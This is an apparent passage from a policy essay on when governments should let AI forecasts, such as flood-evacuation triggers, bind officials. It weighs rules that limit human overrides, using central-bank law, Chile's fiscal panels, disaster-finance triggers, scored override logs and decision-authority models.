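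One objection is that this argument has little to do with flood models. Citizens whose state uses an AI forecast still pay its taxes and elect its governor. Democracies have also long delegated decisions without losing control. For example, legislatures can still change the mandates of independent central banks. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about AI replacing human work across a society, so their argument counts more against moving half of a government's operations to AI agents than against one evacuation trigger.

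Another objection is that AI could strengthen citizens as well as governments. People might use their own systems to read budgets, find unlawful decisions and organise against them, but this depends on who owns the best systems and whom they serve. A third objection questions whether governments listen to people because they need their work. Oil states offer a rough test, since oil revenue makes a government less dependent on taxpayers. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may survive when citizens lose economic leverage, though Norway's government still needs its citizens for nearly everything except the oil money.

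The long-term argument is speculative, and nobody can put a credible probability on it, but the practical point about the warehouse doesn't depend on it. Suppose a second model and a trained forecasting team cost a state 1 million a year. If the state has a 2 percent chance each year of having to abandon its main model, and being unprepared would cost 100 million, the team saves an expected 2 million a year. After ten years in which nobody needed the team, a treasury looking for savings will be tempted to cut it. If it does, the legislature will keep the legal right to take back the decision but have little practical ability to do so.

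### What citizens accept

Polls can't settle who has the right to decide, because people can accept an unjust government or reject a legitimate order. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) warns that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, accuracy or efficiency. Public attitudes still affect how many people will obey an evacuation order, and they give some idea of which justifications citizens find acceptable.

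König and Wenzelburger cite a 2019 survey in which about 30 percent of people in countries such as Germany and the Netherlands could imagine smart machines replacing their politicians. They point out that this might show trust in machines or just dissatisfaction with politicians.

More recent surveys ask about particular uses. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 American adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. About three-quarters thought AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, but a majority wanted it to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country. People seem to draw a distinction close to the one between making a forecast and having the authority to decide.

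In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people for *How Do People Feel about AI?* (2025). Nearly nine in ten thought it important that the government or regulators have the power to stop the use of an AI product that could cause serious harm. Someone could support that power and, without contradiction, oppose letting a governor veto a single forecast.

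Neither survey asked people to choose between a governor's judgement and a binding trigger. A state considering a trigger could ask residents of its flood districts to make that choice, after showing a random half of them how often the model and past governors had been right. If the record made little difference to their answers, better forecasts alone would be unlikely to win their consent.

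## Rules that limit overrides without abolishing them

Residents might reasonably want something between a governor's judgement and a binding trigger. A legislature could let the governor depart from the flood plan only in an emergency, only with published reasons, or only a few times a year. Knowing why a government would limit its own freedom helps in choosing among these rules.

### Why a government might bind itself

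The case for limiting overrides has so far depended on officials being mistaken or corrupt. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives an argument that applies even if officials are competent and honest and share the public's goals.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will never build levees there. But people expect that once houses are standing, levees will be worth their cost and the government will build them, so they build the houses anyway. Each decision is the best one at the time, but the result is a town in a flood plain behind an expensive levee. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the government will later want to abandon the best plan.

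Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. They assume that unemployment $u$ falls below its natural rate $u^*$ only when inflation $x$ is higher than people expected ($x^e$):

$$u=u^*+\lambda(x^e-x).$$

Suppose the natural rate is 5 percent, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the harm to the public is $u+x^2/16$. The table gives the harm for two levels of inflation.

| | Government keeps inflation at 0 | Government creates 4 percent inflation |
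|---|---|---|
| People expect 0 | 5 | 4 |
| People expect 4 percent | 7 | 6 |

Whatever inflation people expect, 4 percent does less harm than zero at the moment the government decides. People therefore come to expect 4 percent, and the harm is 6. If the government could not create inflation, unemployment would be the same and the harm would be only 5.

Time inconsistency is a reason to bind a governor only where other people's preparations depend on what they expect her to do. If hotel owners expect a phone call to keep their hotels open, they won't plan for closing them. But a river's crest doesn't change with anyone's expectations, so time inconsistency is no reason to stop her from correcting a forecast of the crest when she has private information.

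A binding rule can still respond to events. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes a rule that requires the same action in all circumstances, such as never giving flood relief, from one that sets out in advance different responses to different circumstances. A forecast trigger is the second kind of rule. But nobody can list every circumstance beforehand, and if the legislature can waive the rule during a storm, the temptation only moves from the governor to the legislature.

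### An override with a price

One solution to the inflation problem is to appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does. She will resist the temptation to create inflation, but will do too little when a severe shock hits the economy. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a remedy, which *Executive Override of Central Banks* (Salib and Skinner, 2020) summarises. The government keeps the power to override the banker, but faces a political penalty for using it, such as having to disclose what it has done. It then has a reason to override only when the benefit outweighs the penalty.

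The numbers above show how large the penalty for an override should be. In an ordinary year, the government gains 1 by creating inflation, whatever people expect, but the public ends up worse off by 1 because people do expect it. Suppose one year in twenty also brings a shock in which leaving the banker alone does 10 more harm than overriding her. The next table gives the extra harm over twenty years, including the penalty for each override.

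| Cost of an override | Overrides | Harm from expected inflation | Harm from the shock | Cost of overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 10 | 29 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

An override penalty of 12 blocks the one override the country needed. If the penalty is only 0.5, the government still overrides every year and incurs it each time, so the total is worse than with no penalty. Making officials fill in a form that nobody reads has much the same effect as the smaller penalty.

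In Lohmann's model, the threat of an override can be enough to change a central banker's policy. If an override would impose a loss of 3 on the government, a banker who foresees one can adjust her policy until the remaining harm is just under 3, and the government then has no reason to override her. A power that no government has ever used may therefore be working well, or it may be too damaging to use, and the record would look the same in both cases.

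This part of the model doesn't apply to a flood forecast. The threat of an override can't influence a flood model, and its operators shouldn't change a forecast to avoid one. The governor's power to override is therefore useful only if she uses it when the forecast is badly wrong.

### The Treasury's power over the Bank of England

Britain has a law close to Lohmann's idea. The Bank of England has controlled monetary policy, including interest rates, since the late 1990s. But section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury give it directions if the Treasury is satisfied that they are required "in the public interest and by extreme economic circumstances". Several conditions make the power costly to use:

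- the Treasury must first consult the Bank's governor;
- it must lay the order before Parliament;
- the order lapses after 28 sitting days unless both Houses approve it;
- even with approval, it lasts at most three months.

While in force, a Treasury direction suspends the Bank of England's legal duty to keep prices stable. Salib and Ghazaleh (2025) report in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* that the Treasury had never used this power.

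Parliament deliberately left "extreme" undefined. When members pressed a minister for examples in 1997, she thought Britain's exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992 would not have qualified, but that a shock to oil supplies like the one from the Gulf War might. A court would probably be slow to disagree with the Treasury, because the law requires only that the Treasury be satisfied. According to MNI's *Banks Helpless Against Any BOE Reserve Change*, the term has no authoritative legal meaning because nobody has taken a dispute about it to court.

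An older power looks much easier to use. Under a 1946 law, the Treasury can direct the Bank whenever it thinks the public interest requires it. It must consult the governor but doesn't have to tell Parliament or the public. Parliament removed monetary policy from this power in 1998. During the 2007–08 financial crisis, the finance minister, Alistair Darling, asked his officials whether he could use it to direct the Bank's emergency lending, and they advised that this might be legally possible. He decided against it because he thought a public row with the governor would be disastrous at such a time, and people involved came to regard the power as a "nuclear option".

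The law had put almost no limits on this override, but the political damage from using it was too great when a minister most wanted to do so. In 2012 Parliament added a narrower power for financial crises, with specified circumstances and a detailed procedure. A set procedure may make an override easier as well as harder, because a minister who follows one looks less as if she has lost confidence in the Bank.

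Broad powers also attract requests. In 1953 a member of Parliament wanted the Treasury to direct the Bank to speed up its new banknotes so that they would carry the Queen's portrait in time for her coronation. Salib and Skinner note that a minister with a narrow power can refuse such requests more easily, because she can say that the decision isn't hers. A governor could give the same answer to a donor who asks for a forecast to be overridden.

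American law gives the Treasury no comparable power over interest rates, but presidents have informally pressured the Federal Reserve for decades. Salib and Skinner suggest that a narrow, public override power may protect a central bank better than no formal power would. This is plausible, but a comparison of two countries that differ in so many ways can't establish it, especially when the one with the power has never used it. Salib is also a lawyer at the Bank of England, though he wrote in a personal capacity.

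The Covid pandemic shows how hard it is to judge the effect of an unused power. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's adviser, later told Parliament that officials had discussed in 2020 whether they might need emergency powers to make the Bank buy government debt. The finance minister denied that he or Treasury officials had attended meetings on using the power. The Bank expanded its purchases of government debt and has always said it did so to meet its own objectives, although some investors believed it was helping the government to borrow. The official record wouldn't show whether the possibility of a direction influenced anyone.

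### Chile's expert panels

Chile limits politicians at an earlier point, when the forecast is made. Frankel (2011), in *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality*, describes the budget rule that has governed Chile's fiscal policy since 2000. The rule separates lasting revenue from the temporary revenue of a boom, which the government should save. To separate the two, panels of experts estimate the economy's long-run output and the average price of copper over the next ten years.

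Suppose the panel estimates the long-run copper price at 3 dollars a pound while the market price is 4, and each extra dollar brings the government 2 billion a year. The government then has to save 2 billion. A finance minister who could choose the estimate herself might raise it to 3.50, spend 1 billion of the money and still comply with the rule. She might even believe her estimate. Frankel notes that copper prices tend to return to a long-run level but people don't readily perceive this, and that official forecasts are more over-optimistic in booms.

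The rule survived at least one period of strong pressure. In June 2008 President Michelle Bachelet had a low approval rating for her management of the economy, much of which Frankel attributes to resentment that her government had refused to spend soaring copper receipts. He considers the panels, more than the budget rule itself, the key to Chile's success. His comparison with other countries supports this, since the European governments that had a deficit limit but made their own forecasts became more optimistic. But Chile is only one country, and its ministers may have been unusually willing to save.

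The panels stop elected politicians from picking a convenient number but leave them every other decision. A state could protect its flood forecasts in the same way by putting the forecasting office outside the governor's control. The governor could still decline to evacuate on a 12 percent forecast, but she couldn't have it reported as 9 percent.

### Forecast triggers in disaster finance

Disaster agencies sometimes remove the decision as well. In what the United Nations and the Red Cross call anticipatory action, planners agree beforehand on a forecast threshold, a list of actions and a sum of money. When the forecast passes the threshold, the money is released, ideally before the flood arrives. Nobody has to debate whether the danger is real or raise funds during the flood.

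Suppose a forecast ten days ahead triggers a payment of 10 million to families along a river, and half of these forecasts have fallen below the threshold five days later. An official who could cancel payments would save money on these false alarms, but she could also cancel payments to districts that vote against her party. A two-stage trigger would save most of that money without giving her this power. The first forecast could release 1 million to register families and check their telephone numbers, and a second forecast five days later could release the other 9 million if the danger persists. The second forecast would replace the official's override, but families would receive the cash five days later than under a single trigger.

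A missed disaster is harder to deal with. African Risk Capacity insures African governments against drought and uses a model to decide when to pay. In 2016 the model first indicated that Malawi was due no payout, and the correction came only later. A power to veto payments would not have helped, because there was no payment to veto. Malawi needed someone to be able to release money that the model had not triggered.

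Neither side of the insurance contract should hold that power alone. The insured government would gain from every extra payment, and the insurer would save money by refusing. An independent assessor could decide instead, using evidence that the model lacks, such as a survey of crops in the fields. Suppose a payment of 10 million would prevent losses of 40 million in a real drought and do no good otherwise. By the break-even rule for overrides, the assessor should release the money if there is more than a

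$$\frac{10}{30+10}=25\text{ percent}$$

chance that the model has missed a drought.

She would also need a deadline. If the same payment prevents only 15 million of losses when it arrives six months late, a six-month review costs 25 million even if it reaches the right answer. The money should come from a separate reserve, because otherwise each exception would raise other countries' premiums and give them a reason to oppose it.

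Blocking a triggered payment should be much harder than releasing a missed one. Similarly, the governor could be free to order an evacuation below the threshold but need a second official's consent to refuse one above it. That consent should be quick to obtain where evacuation is itself dangerous, as it is for hospital patients.

### Reasons and scored records

The mildest rule is to require written reasons, and British financial regulation has a good version of it. If the Treasury refuses to approve certain technical standards because they conflict with the country's international obligations or negotiations, it must give Parliament its reasons in writing. According to Salib and Skinner, it must also include the regulator's explanation of why it wanted the standards. Readers can then compare the two accounts. A governor's reasons for rejecting a forecast would also be more informative alongside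 a statement from the forecasting office. An agency whose staff override an algorithm every day, however, can't take each case to Parliament.

A log lets an auditor go further and check whether the reasons were any good. For each override that disputes a forecast, the official would record her own probability. The auditor can then calculate the Brier score, which is

$$(\text{stated probability}-\text{outcome})^2,$$

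where the outcome is 1 if a flood came and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an official rejects 100 forecasts of 25 percent because she thinks the true probability is 5 percent.

| Floods after the 100 forecasts | Model's average score | Official's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.048 |
| 15 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| 25 | 0.188 | 0.228 |

With fewer than 15 floods, she did better than the model. With more, she did worse.

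This works for river forecasts, but not where the decision changes or hides the outcome, as when a shipment prevents a shortage or a defendant stays in jail. If the stakes are low, an agency can get around this problem by following the algorithm's recommendation in a small random share of the cases officials wanted to override, as the car parts retailer did with its stores. Overrides made only because officials weigh the harms differently belong in a separate log, where an auditor can check whether officials weigh them consistently.

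Once an agency has scored its officials' past overrides, it might give more freedom to those who do best. Bail judges differ in skill, but hundreds of cases per judge were generally too few to identify the good ones. Shorter records are even less reliable. Suppose 100 officials make 20 overrides each, and every override has an even chance of being right. About six officials will be right at least 14 times by luck. If the agency gives those six wider powers, they will probably be right in about half of their next 20 overrides. With 200 overrides each, an official would almost never be right 70 percent of the time by luck.

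Giving officials wider discretion once they have a proven record is therefore feasible for stock managers but not for governors. Granting discretion by type of case, such as orders for newly opened clinics, may be easier because the agency can then learn from everyone's overrides combined.

### A budget of exceptions

An agency could also give each official a fixed number of overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, analyse how she should spend them. In their model, a default rule gives a scarce resource to the most vulnerable household. A caseworker can override it when another household would benefit more, but she has only $K$ overrides for $T$ periods. If $V(\tau,k)$ is the best total she can expect with $\tau$ periods and $k$ overrides left, she should override whenever the gain is at least

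$$V(\tau-1,k)-V(\tau-1,k-1),$$

which is what the override would be worth if she kept it.

Suppose she has one override left and two weeks to go. Each week, an override has a one-half chance of gaining nothing, a one-quarter chance of gaining 4 and a one-quarter chance of gaining 16. An override saved for the last week is worth 5 on average, so this week she should pass up a gain of 4 but take a gain of 16. If an override instead had a one-half chance of gaining nothing and a one-half chance of gaining 10, a saved override would still be worth 5 on average, but she should use it the first time it would gain 10.

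Pokharel and colleagues prove that how often a decision-maker should override depends only on the shape of the distribution of gains, so multiplying every gain by ten changes nothing. She should wait for the most important cases if a few matter far more than the rest, but use her overrides early if the useful ones all bring about the same gain.

They compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. When more transitional places had opened in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter against the usual pattern. The odds of their doing so were 19 percent lower with an increase of one standard deviation, or about four places. The odds of any departure from the pattern were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to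 Friday.

These records can't show whether a budget improves decisions, because the caseworkers had no algorithm to override and no formal limit on exceptions. The researchers reconstructed the "usual pattern" afterwards with a simple decision tree, and they point out that weekend staffing could explain what happened on Mondays.

The model also leaves out the main reason for having a budget, which is to prevent harmful overrides. It assumes that the caseworker sees the true gain from each override, so she never makes a harmful one and a limit can only prevent good decisions. Evidence from bail and restaurant inspections suggests that officials do make harmful overrides. Suppose an official wants to override 20 cases and would be right in 8. Without a limit, her overrides lead to a net loss of 4 correct decisions. With a budget of 5, she has to choose the cases she is surest about. If she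 is right in 4 of them, there is a net gain of 3. If her confidence is unrelated to her accuracy and she is right in only 2, there is a net loss of 1. The budget helps either way, but it helps more when officials can tell their strong reasons from their weak ones.

A fixed budget of overrides is dangerous when errors come in clusters. If a frozen gauge spoils every forecast for a week, the duty officer could use up a year's overrides within days. Overrides for a confirmed fault should therefore not count against the limit. A budget also suits evacuations poorly, because a governor who uses her last override in June may have a much better reason for one in September.

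### Authority and the effort to stay informed

All these rules reduce an official's power, which may also reduce her interest in the job. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model this effect. An organisation has to give the final say to an official or to an AI system. The AI finds the organisation's best option with probability $E$. The official finds out what the options are worth with probability $e$, which depends on how hard she works, and she would choose an option that gives the organisation only a share $\alpha$ of the best possible benefit $B$. Whoever lacks an answer accepts the other's. The organisation's expected benefit is

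$$e\alpha B+(1-e)EB$$

if the official has the final say and

$$EB+(1-E)e\alpha B$$

if the AI has it.

The official works harder when she has the final say, because her findings then count even if the AI also has an answer. When the AI decides, her effort is wasted whenever the AI succeeds, and she may "fall asleep at the wheel". Suppose $B$ is 100, the AI succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the official values the AI's choice half as much as her own. Effort $e$ costs her $e^2/2$, on a scale where her preferred option is worth 1 to her.

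| | Official has the final say | AI has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the official finds an answer | 70 percent | 40 percent |
| Expected benefit if $\alpha$ is 0.9 | 81 | 74 |
| Expected benefit if $\alpha$ is 0.5 | 53 | 68 |

When her aims are close to the organisation's, it does better to leave her in charge, although the AI's answers are better than hers. If she worked equally little in both cases, the AI should decide. When her aims are far from the organisation's, as with a captured governor, extra effort doesn't make up for her choices. The AI should also have the final say if $E$ is at least as large as $\alpha$. (A special case in the working paper implies that the AI should win even in the 81 to 74 comparison, but the algebra there appears to invert the ratio of the two effort levels.)

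In the model, an organisation might even prefer a less reliable AI, or one whose choices annoy the official, to keep her making an effort. Either would be a dangerous way to keep a flood duty officer attentive. It is safer to have her record her own estimate before she sees the forecast.

Athey and colleagues offer a theory without data, and they make generous assumptions about both the official and the AI. In their theory, the official never misreads what she has found, and the AI either gives the right answer or gives none. A flood model with a frozen gauge, however, gives a wrong answer without warning. An alert official is then more valuable than in their theory, but only if she can recognise the error.

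The theory supports limiting the number of overrides rather than banning them, because an official who may never override has little reason to study the files. With a limit of five overrides a year, the official has to study many files to find the five that deserve one.

### Ways around the rules

An official who dislikes a limit will look for a way round it, and each design leaves at least one.

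| Rule | How to evade it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency power | Get the same result through private pressure | Publish contacts between the two offices |
| Independent panel | Appoint friendly experts | Stagger their terms and let several bodies appoint them |
| Forecast trigger | Move the threshold when a storm is coming | Delay any change until the next season |
| Written reasons | Give the same vague reason every time | Publish the forecasters' account beside it |
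| Scored log | Have the forecast changed before anyone logs it | Archive each forecast before officials see it |
| Budget of exceptions | Make one exception cover a whole region | Count the people affected |
| Freedom for a proven record | Build the record on easy cases, then do a favour | Score cases by what is at stake |

Some of these routes are open and legal. Richard Tice of Reform UK has suggested that one or two Treasury officials should sit on the committee that sets British interest rates, according to City AM's *Reform UK*. A Treasury official can already attend and speak but not vote. If Treasury officials could vote, the government would have a say at every meeting and would never need to declare an emergency. Parliament is entitled to change the rule openly in this way, but the conditions in section 19 would then protect much less than they do now.

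Delay is the hardest evasion to detect. A governor bound by a trigger can sign the evacuation order on time but send the buses six hours late, and the delay won't appear in a log of overrides. To find it, an auditor would have to compare the planned and actual departure times. One slow evacuation proves little, because officials can also be late for innocent reasons. Repeated delays in districts where a donor owns hotels would be much stronger evidence of evasion.

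Delaying changes to the rule can also benefit the public. If a legislature can change the threshold at any time, but changes take effect only after the current flood season, it keeps its authority over the rule but cannot bend it for a particular storm. Green would have an elected body approve an algorithm before an agency uses it. That body could approve the threshold, the override rule and the date of the next review in the same vote, before anyone knows whose hotels a storm will affect.
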